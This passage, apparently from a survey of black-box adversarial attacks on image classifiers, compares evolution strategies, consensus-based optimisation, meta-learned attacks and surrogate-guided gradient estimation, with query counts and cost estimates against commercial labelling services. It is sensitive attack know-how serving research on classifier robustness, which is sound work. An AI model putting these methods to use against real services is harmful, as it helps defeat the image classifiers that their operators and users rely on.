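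The inventors of natural evolution strategies (NES) introduced them as a new class of evolutionary algorithms. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) argues that evolution strategies seek a distribution whose samples do well on average, rather than the gradient at any single point. They do not rely on tiny perturbations, and when the distribution is wide, the search can move in a different direction from that gradient.

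For example, adding a fine ripple, −0.05·sin(40·z1), to the two-tile margin changes the true slope for the left tile at the unaltered image to 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, which points away from success. Blurring with σ = 0.1 almost removes the ripple and gives a slope of 0.60. With σ = 0.02, which corresponds to 0.001 in pixel values when ε = 0.05, the slope is −0.85 and still points away from success.

Whether NES acts as an evolutionary algorithm or a gradient estimator depends on how the attacker uses it. With a tiny, fixed σ, the attack of Ilyas and colleagues is effectively a gradient estimator. It adapts only the centre of its mutation distribution. It also leaves out the "natural" part of NES, a correction that Wierstra and colleagues introduced because plain gradient steps grow as 1/σ and overshoot when the distribution narrows. With σ fixed, the correction only rescales the gradient, and a sign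 step ignores the scale. NES needed less than a sixth of the queries of a basic genetic algorithm in the GenAttack experiments, which is evidence for gradient estimation rather than evolutionary search.

Some recent methods deliberately use the blur that a wide distribution produces. Xu (2026), in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*, starts with a wide distribution and narrows it, and replaces the objective f with an exponential of f so that the best samples count for more. Xu attacked ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images, targeting the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Each attack had 3,000 steps of 10 samples. The version that shrank the distribution's width σ succeeded on 78% of images, compared with 47% for the version with a fixed σ, and the perturbations were about the same size. There was no ε limit, but the average ℓ2 norm was close to that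 of changing every pixel value by 0.046.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES adapts the whole search distribution by updating a centre m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. The matrix describes how far the distribution stretches in each direction and which variables tend to change together.

1. Draw a set of perturbations m + σy, where y comes from a normal distribution with covariance C. Query each one.
2. Rank them by margin and keep the better half, giving the highest weights to the best.
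3. Move m to the weighted average of the perturbations kept.
4. Mix into C a little of the weighted average of y·yᵀ over the perturbations kept, so that the distribution stretches along directions that worked. A second term does the same for the path that m has taken over recent generations.
5. Compare the length of that path with the length expected if selection were random. If the path is longer, successive moves agree and σ grows. If it is shorter, the moves cancel out and σ shrinks.

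Suppose m is (0, 0) in the two-tile example, σ is 0.5 and C is the identity matrix, so the distribution is round. Four draws give (0.5, 0.3), (0.4, −0.5), (−0.3, 0.6) and (−0.5, −0.2), with margins of −0.41, −0.71, −0.80 and −1.16. Averaging the two best draws with weights 2/3 and 1/3 moves the centre to (0.47, 0.03), where the margin is −0.51. For these two draws, the weighted average of y² is 0.88 for the left tile and 0.57 for the right. The next distribution is therefore slightly wider along the left tile, which has more influence on the margin.

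Steps 2 to 5 use only the ranking of the candidates, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the search unchanged. The search therefore suits services whose scores are not probabilities, and attackers who see only labels can rank candidates by distance from the original image instead. But a ranking discards information. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) use this loss to protect training data when they tune language models with CMA-ES and similar methods. The loss also limits what an attacker can learn, because the order of 25 candidates carries at most 84 bits, or about 3.3 bits per query, however precise the scores are. NES in its plain form uses the differences between scores, although Wierstra and colleagues also describe a version that uses ranks.

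The size of the covariance matrix is the main obstacle on images. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the matrix has about 22.7 billion entries. Xu left CMA-ES out of the ImageNet tests because it needed 165 GB of memory per iteration. On a grid of 50 by 50 tiles with three colour channels, the matrix has 56 million entries and fits in half a gigabyte.

The covariance matrix C takes a lot of memory, and its millions of entries are also too many to estimate from a few thousand queries. The standard settings therefore use a learning rate for C of the order of 1/d², so in thousands of dimensions the distribution stays nearly spherical throughout a typical attack. A common alternative keeps only the diagonal of C, one variance per dimension, which the search can learn much faster. CG-Attack instead learns much of the distribution's shape from surrogate classifiers before the attack.

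### Evolution strategies on tiles

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) combined tiles with several evolution strategies in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*. They also tried a (1+1) strategy, which has one parent and one child per generation and keeps the better of the two. They drew its mutations from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large jumps.

The table gives the mean number of queries for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with ε = 0.05 and each failure counted as the full budget of 10,000.

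| Method | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, full matrix | 705 | 270 | 229 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal only | 798 | 360 | 184 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal only, every tile at −ε or +ε | 644 | 532 | 260 |
| (1+1) with Cauchy mutations | 766 | 257 | 67 |

On Inception v3, all four needed at most about half as many queries as the tiled bandit attack. The full matrix helped little on these attacks, since a method with no matrix and only one parent beat the full-matrix method on two of the three networks. Restricting the tiles to −ε and +ε cut the median number of queries on Inception v3 from 189 to 20 but raised the mean on the other two networks, so it mainly speeds up attacks on easy images.

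For targeted attacks, a full covariance matrix works better than a diagonal one. On Inception v3 with a budget of 100,000 queries, full CMA-ES succeeded on every image with a mean of 6,662 queries. The diagonal version failed on 6% of images, and its mean rises to about 12,400 queries when those failures are included.

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared CMA-ES, NES and a (1+1) strategy on a grid of 32 by 32 tiles. The (1+1) strategy used normal mutations and the one-fifth rule, which enlarges the steps if more than a fifth of the children improve on their parent and shrinks them otherwise. The budget was 10,000 queries. Each cell below gives the success rate on ResNet-50, then the mean number of queries, including failures.

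| Attack | (1+1) | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 70.7%; 2,994 | 89.8%; 1,496 | 99.9%; 294 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 22.1%; 8,010 | 35.7%; 6,936 | 83.5%; 3,219 |
| Targeted | 6.2%; 9,640 | 4.2%; 9,702 | 77.1%; 5,485 |

CMA-ES won by a wide margin in every row. Qiu and colleagues suggest that its population of 25 helped it explore, but leave this for further tests. The covariance matrix is an unlikely cause, because under standard settings it can hardly have changed over 400 generations in 3,072 dimensions. Ranking, averaging over many candidates and controlling the step size are more plausible causes.

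The NES in this test was also far weaker than the one Ilyas and colleagues used, because it had a population of one and so based each update on a single query instead of 25 pairs of queries. With the plain formula, such an update consists mostly of a constant term that cancels when queries are paired. The result is therefore not good evidence that CMA-ES beats NES as attackers normally run it.

The (1+1) strategy either succeeded almost at once or not at all. At ε = 0.05, its successful attacks took an average of 88.5 queries of the 10,000 allowed. As in the Bayesian attack of Shukla and colleagues, clipping standard normal values to ±0.05 put nearly every tile at one of the two limits from the start. This gives a strong first guess, but small mutations from there often leave the image unchanged. For example, a tile with a stored value of 1 adds 0.05 to the image, and it still does if a mutation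 changes the stored value to 0.9. Such a mutation counts as a failure, so the one-fifth rule shrinks the steps further. This explanation assumes that Qiu and colleagues clipped the image but not the stored values; they do not specify whether they did.

Against ResNet-50, with the same ε and budget, Qiu and colleagues' (1+1) strategy failed on 29.3% of images, while Meunier and colleagues' (1+1) strategy with Cauchy mutations failed on 0.4%. The experiments also differed in their objective functions and other settings, so the mutations may not explain the whole gap. Still, the size of the gap shows that knowing an attack uses a (1+1) strategy is not enough to predict how well it will perform.

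### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith and colleagues tested a newer population method, consensus-based optimisation (CBO). It keeps a set of perturbations, called particles, and computes their average weighted by e^(α·f), where f is the margin. This average is the consensus point. A large α gives nearly all the weight to the best particle. Each particle moves towards the consensus point, with added random noise proportional to its distance from that point, so the search narrows as the particles come together.

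Roith and colleagues proved a link between NES and consensus hopping, a simplified relative of CBO in which all particles jump to the consensus point and then scatter around it with a fixed spread. The consensus point thus corresponds to the centre μ in NES, and it moves by a weighted average of the random vectors. For the four queries in the two-tile example and α = 10, the new consensus point is (0.054, 0.029), in almost exactly the same direction as the gradient (0.6, 0.3).

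The proof shows that, for smooth functions and infinitely many samples, one round of either method with suitable settings equals a gradient step of size τ plus an error of order τ^1.5. The margin of a real network is often not smooth, and an attacker has only 50 samples. Still, the two methods performed almost identically in most tests. On targeted CIFAR-10 attacks over all 3,072 pixel values, with ε = 0.05, NES averaged 1,823 queries and consensus hopping averaged 1,833.

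CBO itself behaved differently, averaging 494 queries on the same task, while diagonal CMA-ES took 840. On ImageNet, CBO's performance depended heavily on the search space. The table shows untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 10,000 queries, again giving the success rate first, then the mean query count with failures included. For waves and squares, Roith and colleagues also replaced CBO's usual noise by adding a single wave or a random square to each particle.

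| Search space | NES | CBO | CBO with adapted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | 99.8%; 1,054 | 99.9%; 259 | not tested |
| Low-frequency waves, ℓ2 limit 3 | 91.8%; 3,320 | 33.7%; 6,947 | 77.0%; 3,101 |
| Squares, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | 82.8%; 3,946 | 90.5%; 1,214 | 100%; 96 |

On tiles, CBO used a quarter as many queries as NES and about as many as the full CMA-ES of Meunier and colleagues. Part of its lead over NES comes from how the two methods begin. CBO's particles are full-sized perturbations, any of which may succeed, and on VGG16 the attack succeeded on at least half of the images within the first 10 queries. NES uses 50 queries to estimate each gradient and one to check the new image, so only one query in 51 is a real attempt.

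That head start matters less in targeted attacks, where random perturbations rarely hit the chosen class. On Inception v3 tiles with a budget of 100,000 queries, and with failures included, CBO averaged 16,185 queries, NES 10,452 and full CMA-ES 6,662. CBO compared better with NES on the other two models. On VGG16 it averaged 3,595 queries to NES's 4,668, and on ResNet-50 its median was lower, although its mean was slightly higher. These results are more mixed than Roith and colleagues' conclusion that CBO is unsuited to such hard cases.

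CBO matched differential evolution on one-pixel attacks, where NES has almost no gradient to follow. On VGG16, CBO succeeded on 11.0% of images, differential evolution on 11.1% and NES on 3.1%. CBO also came close to Square Attack on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks. With a million queries per image, CBO lowered the classifier's accuracy to 88.5% and Square Attack to 88.3%. A standard white-box gradient attack lowered it only to 89.6%.

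Square Attack still outperformed CBO on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50, it averaged 73 queries, while CBO averaged 96 even when it used Square Attack's random squares. CBO's earlier version searched over the positions and sizes of 50 squares with fixed colours and needed 1,214 queries. The new version also used 10 particles instead of 50, so the random squares may not explain the whole improvement.

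Averaging may still limit CBO's performance. When Roith and colleagues switched off the drift towards the consensus point, the attack on Inception v3 needed more queries, so sharing information among the particles helps. But the average of several perturbations at the corners of the ε-cube lies inside the cube, where it uses less of the permitted change. In a test with five particles, a larger α moved the consensus point closer to the single best particle, which reduced this effect and strengthened the attack.

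## Meta-learning from earlier attacks

Consensus-based optimisation, like most of the search methods described so far, starts each attack without using what earlier attacks revealed about the target model. Meta-learning methods use what they learned from practice attacks on other classifiers or images.

### Two nested loops

Meta-learning consists of two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop adapts to a single task from a small amount of data. The outer loop runs over many tasks and improves the starting point for that adaptation. Write θ for the numbers to be learned, such as the weights of a neural network, and Lᵢ(θ) for their loss on task i. The inner loop takes one or more gradient steps:

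θᵢ′ = θ − α·∇Lᵢ(θ)

Reptile, a simple rule from 2018, then moves the starting point towards the average of the adapted versions:

θ ← θ + β·(1/n)·Σ(θᵢ′ − θ)

α and β are step sizes, and n is the number of tasks in the round. After meta-training, the attacker starts from θ and runs the inner loop on the real target, using queries as the data.

With a single inner step, θᵢ′ − θ is −α·∇Lᵢ(θ), so the outer update is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, the same as training on all the tasks pooled together. With several steps, Reptile tends to move θ towards values from which adaptation is quick. MAML, an older rule, optimises for this directly. It measures the loss of each adapted version on fresh data from the same task and changes θ to reduce it, which takes more computation because the gradient has to pass back through the inner steps.

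A meta-training task can be another classifier, another image, or a pairing of the two. If each task is a classifier, meta-training captures what the gradients of different classifiers have in common, which helps only if the target resembles the classifiers used in meta-training. If each task is an image, it captures how successful perturbations depend on the image, which helps only if the new image resembles the earlier ones.

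### A learned direction on two tiles

Suppose the attacker has two local classifiers whose margins on the two-tile image have slopes (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). The target's slopes are (0.6, 0.3), but the attacker doesn't know them. The attacker learns one direction g, using the squared distance between g and each classifier's slopes as the loss, with α = 1/4 and β = 1. Starting from g = (0, 0), one inner step for each classifier moves g halfway to that classifier's slopes, giving (0.35, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.25). Their average, (0.25, 0.2), becomes the new g. Each further round halves the remaining distance to (0.5, 0.4), the average of the two classifiers' slopes.

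Both components of (0.5, 0.4) are positive, so the attacker raises both tiles to the limit. The first query, at (1, 1), returns a margin of 0.1 and succeeds.

If the local classifiers respond to the right tile in the opposite way, the learned direction might be (0.5, −0.4). The attacker then queries (1, −1) first and gets −0.5. This value doesn't show which tile has the wrong sign, so the attacker has to test them. Lowering the left tile to 0.9 gives −0.56, which confirms its sign. Raising the right tile to −0.9 gives −0.47, so its sign is wrong, and the fourth query, at (1, 1), succeeds. Testing the right tile first would have saved one query.

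A misleading lesson from earlier attacks does little harm in this example because there are only two signs to check. A real image has thousands, and correcting the lesson can take most of the queries.

### Predicting the gradient

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to predict a classifier's gradient at a given image, treating each classifier as a separate meta-learning task. For attacks on CIFAR-10, they computed the gradients of three local classifiers on training images and used Reptile to reduce the squared error of the network's predictions.

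1. Predict the gradient at the current image and select the 500 pixel values with the largest predictions.
2. Move only those values along the predicted gradient and query the result. Stop if the model errs.
3. At every fifth step, measure the slopes of the selected values by finite differences instead. Use the measured slopes for that step, and train the predictor briefly to match them.

Each correction measures 500 slopes at two queries each, so it takes 1,000 queries, while the four steps before it take one query each. The average attack on CIFAR-10 took 1,583 queries, enough for only one or two corrections.

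The attack does not enforce a fixed ε. Du and colleagues instead report the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations, which was similar for most of the attacks they compared. In the table below, AutoZOOM is a version of ZOO that searches a smaller space. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images.

| Task | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, untargeted | AutoZOOM | 100% | 3,112 |
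| | Bandit | 91% | 4,491 |
| | Gradient predictor | 94% | 1,583 |
| tiny-ImageNet, VGG19, untargeted | AutoZOOM | 100% | 8,904 |
| | Bandit | 78% | 9,159 |
| | Gradient predictor | 99% | 3,278 |
| tiny-ImageNet, VGG19, targeted | AutoZOOM | 87% | 53,778 |
| | Gradient predictor | 54% | 11,498 |

The untargeted results are good. In the targeted test the predictor failed on nearly half of the images, so its low mean says little.

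On a ResNet-34 for tiny-ImageNet, the gradients used in untargeted attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with the true gradients. By the k/d rule, estimating a single gradient that well from pairs of random queries would take about 3,100 queries. The predictor used 3,268 for a whole attack, because it keeps what it has learned from one step to the next.

How much of this comes from meta-training? Du and colleagues tested several versions on handwritten digits. The meta-trained predictor averaged 1,103 queries. A predictor with random initial weights, which learned only from the corrections during the attack, averaged 1,721 and succeeded on 91% of images instead of all of them. So meta-training saved about a third of the queries, and the rest of the attack's efficiency was there without it. (Elsewhere the paper gives 749 queries for what seems to be the same meta-trained attack,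 and does not explain the difference.)

A predictor trained in the ordinary way on one classifier needed 1,899 queries, no fewer than the untrained one. Du and colleagues take this as support for meta-training, but the comparison changes both the training rule and the number of classifiers. Their published algorithm shows a single inner step, although the text allows for more. If they used only one step, their Reptile training was ordinary training on pooled classifiers, and the benefit came from the variety of classifiers.

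The lesson itself seems fairly general. A predictor trained for CIFAR-10 needed only 11% more queries on tiny-ImageNet's VGG19 than one trained for tiny-ImageNet.

### Simulating the target

In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Ma, Chen and Yong meta-trained a surrogate classifier, the Simulator, to copy the scores of any new model after seeing a few of them. To make each training task, they ran the bandit attack on an image against one of 14 local networks and recorded 100 pairs of queries with the network's scores. The inner loop trains the Simulator on the first 50 pairs. The outer loop measures its error on the last 50 and adjusts the starting weights, as in MAML. This split imitates a real attack, in which the Simulator has to predict later scores from earlier ones.

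1. Run the bandit attack for ten steps, sending both queries of each step to the target.
2. Fine-tune the Simulator on the target's answers.
3. Continue the bandit attack, but send only every fifth pair to the target and the other four pairs to the Simulator. After each real pair, fine-tune the Simulator again on the most recent answers.

In the Simulator paper's experiments, the attack reduces queries by a factor of about two at best, far less than the several orders of magnitude claimed in the abstract. On PyramidNet-272, a large CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ2 limit of 4.6, the bandit attack averaged 151 queries and the version with the meta-trained Simulator averaged 92. With an untrained network in the Simulator's place, the average was 105, and with one trained ordinarily on the same data it was 102. All versions succeeded on every image, so the means are comparable. Fine-tuning a blank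 network during the attack accounts for 46 of the 59 queries saved, and advance training of any kind for only 13.

Even a blank network helps, probably because the bandit attack tolerates poor gradient estimates and steps on a local network use no queries. With one real query pair every five steps, 92 queries correspond to about 190 steps, compared with about 75 for the plain bandit attack. The Simulator's steps are worse on average, but the attacker can take many more of them per query. P-RGF, which uses an ordinary surrogate classifier without meta-training, averaged 64 queries on this network.

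The ℓ∞ results are weaker than they look. The table covers untargeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell shows the success rate, the mean query count over successful attacks, and the mean query count over all attacks, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

| Network | Bandit | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet-272 | 99.6%; 1,015; 1,051 | 96.5%; 779; 1,102 |
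| GDAS | 100%; 391; 391 | 99.9%; 248; 258 |
| WRN-28 | 99.4%; 611; 667 | 98.1%; 466; 647 |
| WRN-40 | 99.9%; 542; 551 | 98.8%; 419; 534 |

Counting only successful attacks, the Simulator uses at least about a quarter fewer queries than the plain bandit attack on every network. When failed attacks are included, it uses a third fewer on GDAS and 3% fewer on the two WRN networks, but slightly more on PyramidNet-272. It does better on tiny-ImageNet, where it uses 16% to 26% fewer queries on three networks, including failed attacks.

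Ma and colleagues also retested the gradient predictor, with results that seem to contradict those of Du and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 tests with the ℓ2 limit, it averaged between 1,611 and 2,359 queries, while the bandit attack never averaged more than 151. The size of the perturbation probably explains most of this difference. The limit of 4.6 is more than 13 times the average perturbation in Du and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. With a limit this large, the bandit attack succeeds almost at once, but the predictor still needs queries for its corrections. Even with the 128 selected values that Ma and colleagues describe, one correction takes 256 queries, more than the average bandit attack on any of these networks. The gradient predictor may still be a sensible choice when the perturbation has to be very small.

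### Learning where to start

A simpler idea is to learn only the starting perturbation. In *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning*, Fu, Sun and Wang (2022) learn one perturbation v per target class, to be added to any image. In each round, they move v one step along the average gradient of four surrogate classifiers on a batch of images, which gives an adapted version v′. They then update v using the gradient at v′ on a second batch. The aim is a perturbation that becomes effective on any image after little adaptation.

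The attack first queries the image plus v. If that fails, the attacker estimates gradients from 14 random directions at a time and adds momentum to the steps. Fu, Sun and Wang ran targeted attacks on 900 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 600 queries per image. On VGG13, the learned start had a success rate of 96.3% and a mean of 130 queries, compared with 88.4% and 240 queries for a random start of the same size. When failed attacks are counted as 600 queries, the learned start used 48% fewer queries than the random start on VGG13 and between 33% and 57% fewer across all five networks.

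Fu, Sun and Wang did not compare v with a universal perturbation trained in the ordinary way, so their test shows that a learned start helps, but not whether the nested loops do. The saving over a random start fell to between 13% and 40% when they trained v on animals, attacked pictures of vehicles and changed the target class.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, replace the crude starting point of one perturbation for all images with a learned generator, a network that turns an image and a random vector into a perturbation for that image. Their method, MCG (Meta Conditional Generator), treats each image as a task. They first train the generator to reproduce perturbations from a white-box attack on a surrogate classifier. They then apply Reptile, which takes 16 images at a time, adapts the generator to each with four gradient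 steps on the surrogate's loss, and moves the shared weights towards the average of the 16 adapted versions.

An attack on a new image has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the last layers of the surrogate to match the scores that the target returned in earlier attacks.
2. Fine-tune the generator on the new image, using the updated surrogate.
3. Draw a perturbation from the generator and pass it to an existing attack, such as Square Attack, as its starting point. Record the target's scores for later use.

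Only the third stage sends search queries to the target. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the generator cut Square Attack's mean from 227 queries to 40, and on an ImageNet ResNet-18 from 73 to 32. More than half of these attacks succeeded on the first query. Yin and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the ImageNet network:

| Start given to Square Attack | Success on first query | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
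| Its own stripes | not reported | 72.8 |
| Generator without meta-training | 35.2% | 48.6 |
| Meta-trained generator, fixed surrogate | 57.9% | 35.3 |
| Meta-trained generator, surrogate updated from earlier attacks | 60.1% | 31.7 |

Of the 41 queries saved, 24 came from the generator without meta-training and 13 from meta-training together with fine-tuning on the new image. Only about 4 came from using the target's answers in earlier attacks, the part of the method closest to learning from experience with the target.

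The choice of meta-learning rule made little difference on three of four CIFAR-10 networks. On the fourth, VGG-19, the attack used a mean of 58 queries with Reptile and 107 with MAML.

Because the surrogate and the target had the same training data in these tests, Yin and colleagues also split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five, and trained the surrogate on one and the target on the other. Square Attack's mean on ResNet-18 then fell only from 288 to 220, and SignHunter's rose from 142 to 161. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 transferred better to CIFAR-100, which has different classes but similar small photographs, and cut Square Attack's mean there from 104 to 48.

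A test on Imagga, a commercial image-labelling service, is closer to a real attack, since nobody outside the company knows its training data. The goal was to remove the top three labels from each of 100 photographs within 500 queries. Square Attack alone succeeded on 49% of the photographs, and adding the generator raised this to 69%. The mean number of queries fell from 280 to 164, with each failure counted as 500.

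### Learning how to move

Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, kept Square Attack's starting stripes but learned how it should choose its squares. They replaced its fixed size schedule and its uniform random choice among the eight extreme colours with two neural networks, each with two hidden layers of ten units.

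The size controller has two inputs, the number of queries so far and a running average of how often recent squares raised the loss. It resembles the one-fifth rule of evolution strategies, except that training determines how the size responds to success. The colour controller keeps a success record for each of the eight colours and draws the successful ones more often, but gives every colour a minimum probability.

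Yatsura and colleagues' formal objective averages over classifiers and images, but they meta-trained on one local classifier and 1,000 images, with 1,000 queries per image. Backpropagating through an entire attack would give very noisy gradients, so they trained the controllers to make each proposal raise the loss immediately, ignoring its effect on later steps. The inner loop has no gradient steps, because the controllers' weights stay fixed during an attack and the adaptation comes entirely from the success records.

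The learned size controller keeps the squares large for longer when large squares are working. On one network, the colour controller chose black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% if all colours were equally likely.

Yatsura and colleagues measured the accuracy that remains after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Across 16 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, the controllers lowered accuracy at 500 queries by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of two hand-made schedules. The gain fell to 3.9 points at 1,000 queries, 1.6 at 2,500 and 0.4 at 5,000, so the controllers help mainly when queries are limited. In a test on one of these models, the size controller produced almost all of the gain at small query budgets.

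The paper highlights an improvement of up to 20%, but the gains are larger in targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet models. With 2,500 queries against ResNet-50, the share of images that the model first classified correctly and the attack then failed to move to the target class fell from 62.5% to 27.8%. Yatsura and colleagues note that the gains depend partly on how well the hand-made schedule suits the problem. Square Attack's targeted schedule starts with squares covering 1% of the image, which may be a poor choice for small query budgets. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the controllers were slightly worse than the original schedule at 2,500 and 5,000 queries.

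These controllers take only query counts and success rates as input, not the image. That probably explains why controllers trained on CIFAR-10 work on ImageNet without retraining, whereas MCG's generator becomes much less useful when the classes change.

### Two borderline cases

A neural process is a network trained on many functions to predict a new one, with uncertainty, from a few observed values. It serves the same purpose as a Gaussian process, but it learns from data which functions to expect instead of relying on a kernel. Training one on the margins from many earlier attacks would be a natural way to combine meta-learning and Bayesian optimisation.

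NP-Attack is named after neural processes, but it uses them to represent images rather than margins. According to Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, the attack encodes the image as a short code, adds a random perturbation to the code, decodes the result and queries the target model with it. Like meta-learning, it brings knowledge from training on many images into each attack, but its search is closer to the latent-space attacks than to Bayesian optimisation.

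Krone and colleagues' own attack, RIBA, borrows from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In RIBA, the action is a perturbation and the reward is its margin. The actor holds a normal distribution over perturbations, and the critic is a small network that uses all the queries so far to predict the margin of any perturbation. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times, then updates the actor 120 times using the critic's predictions instead of further queries.

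RIBA trains a new actor and critic for every image and discards them afterwards. Because it learns only within each attack, it is not meta-learning by the definition above. It is closer to an evolution strategy with a model of the loss, although the critic, unlike a Gaussian process, does not estimate its uncertainty. Other reinforcement-learning attacks, such as RLAB and QTRL, train an agent beforehand. Krone and colleagues object that this departs from the usual aim of finding each perturbation independently.

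On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ε = 8/255, RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square Attack averaged 147. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, RIBA had a lower median than Square Attack (79 queries versus 102) but a higher mean (311 versus 204). On Inception v3, Square Attack had the lower mean and median.

Even here, some learning across attacks took place outside the algorithm. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on attacks against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and then kept them for every experiment. Moving one setting, which controls how widely the actor spreads its perturbations, away from its usual value cut the mean number of queries from 306 to 107. The researchers in effect ran the outer loop by hand, and the reported query counts exclude the queries used for tuning.

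### What the query count leaves out

The main objection to meta-learning attacks is that their query counts start only after the training is finished. The training needs data, local classifiers and computing time, which a method like Square Attack does not. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, the requirements were roughly these:

| What the method learns | Local classifiers | Training material |
|---|---|---|
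| Gradient predictor | 3 | Gradients on 10,000 images |
| Simulator | 14 | 6 million recorded queries |
| Starting perturbation | 4 | 1,000 images, 20 passes |
| MCG's generator | 1 | The full CIFAR-10 training set |
| Square Attack's controllers | 1 | 10 million queries with gradients |

The usual reply is that the attacker trains once and reuses the result in many attacks. Whether this saves queries overall depends on the number of attacks, and Ma and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the break-even point. Their 30,000 training tasks, at 100 pairs each, contain 6 million queries to local networks. On PyramidNet-272, the Simulator saved 59 queries per image compared with the bandit attack. If a training query counted the same as a real one, the attacker would break even after about 102,000 images. Compared with the untrained network, which already saved most of those queries, the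 Simulator saved 13 per image, and the attacker would break even after about 462,000 images.

Local queries are much cheaper than real ones, though, so money is a fairer measure. Training the Simulator took 72 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $72 at an assumed $1 an hour. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, saving 59 queries per image is worth about 14 cents, so the attacker breaks even after roughly 510 images. Compared with the untrained network, breaking even takes about 2,300 images. Both figures are too low, because they leave out training the 14 networks, running the 30,000 practice attacks and fine-tuning the Simulator during each real attack.

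Training takes many more queries if the attacker has no local classifiers and can only query the models used for training. Du and colleagues tested this case on handwritten digits, using finite differences to estimate the training gradients of four models. The resulting predictor was almost as good as the original, needing 1,130 queries per attack compared with 1,103. But estimating one full gradient of a 784-pixel digit takes 1,568 queries. If they used 10,000 images per model, as in their other experiments, the training took about 63 million queries. The trained predictor saved 591 queries per attack over the untrained one, so it would take some 106,000 attacks to save as many queries as the training used.

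These sums matter little to an attacker limited mainly by a rate limit or a detector. Training on local models sends no queries to the target, and an attack that succeeds on its first query gives a detector no series of similar images to find. A researcher comparing search methods has more reason to count the training, since an attack that draws on 14 classifiers has far more information than one that starts with nothing. The fairest comparison gives both attacks the same local classifiers and lets the rival use them without meta-training. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that this test can be demanding. An ordinary transfer attack with momentum, run on MCG's surrogate, fooled the ImageNet network WRN-50 on 66.8% of images, while MCG's standard generator fooled it on 51.3% with its first query. Training the generator on that attack's perturbations raised its rate to 69.3%, 2.5 points above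 the transfer attack.

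## A local classifier as prior knowledge for the search

The transfer attack that came close to MCG used a surrogate classifier without meta-training. Transferring a finished perturbation is the simplest use of a surrogate. An attacker can also use the surrogate's gradient to steer a search on the target, or use its loss function as a first guess at the target's.

In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran a strong transfer attack against five ImageNet classifiers, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The attack fooled them on 44% to 69% of images, depending on the target. For the remaining images, the attacker needs a way to correct the surrogate's mistakes using the target's outputs.

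### Tilting random directions towards a gradient

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, proposed P-RGF, which estimates gradients from random directions much as NES does but tilts them towards the surrogate's gradient. If v is that gradient scaled to length 1, each direction is

u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·r

where r is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. The attacker then combines the slopes along q such directions in the usual way.

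The best λ depends on α, the cosine between v and the target's true gradient. In d dimensions, λ should be 0 if α² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2), 1 if α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), and rise steadily in between. For Inception v3 and 50 directions, these limits correspond to cosines of about 0.002 and 0.019. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of about 0.019 is almost perpendicular to the true one, but it is good enough to use alone because 50 random directions would only reach about 0.014. When λ is 1, P-RGF skips the 50 queries and steps along v.

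To estimate α, the attacker divides the slope along v by the length of the true gradient. One extra query gives the slope. To estimate the length, the attacker measures slopes along a few random directions, multiplies their mean square by d and takes the square root. With ten directions, the estimate of the squared length is typically off by about 45%. The length changes slowly, so P-RGF measures it only occasionally.

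Yang and colleagues tested P-RGF, again with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and counted each failure as 10,000 queries. Compared with the same method without a surrogate, P-RGF used 77% fewer queries on ResNet-50, 36% fewer on Inception v3 and 18% fewer on VGG16. ResNet-50 is a shallower version of the surrogate, so its gradients are probably the most similar.

### A prior over the whole loss function

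*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses the surrogate's loss at every point, whereas a gradient describes the surrogate at a single point. Its method, P-BO (prior-guided Bayesian optimisation), changes the prior mean of the Gaussian process from zero to λf′(z), where f′ is the surrogate's loss and λ is a weight.

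The difference f − λf′ then has a prior mean of zero, so the ordinary formulas apply to it. The attacker computes the surrogate's losses v′ at the queried points, fits the process to the differences v − λv′, and adds λf′ back:

μ(z) = λf′(z) + k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ (v − λv′)

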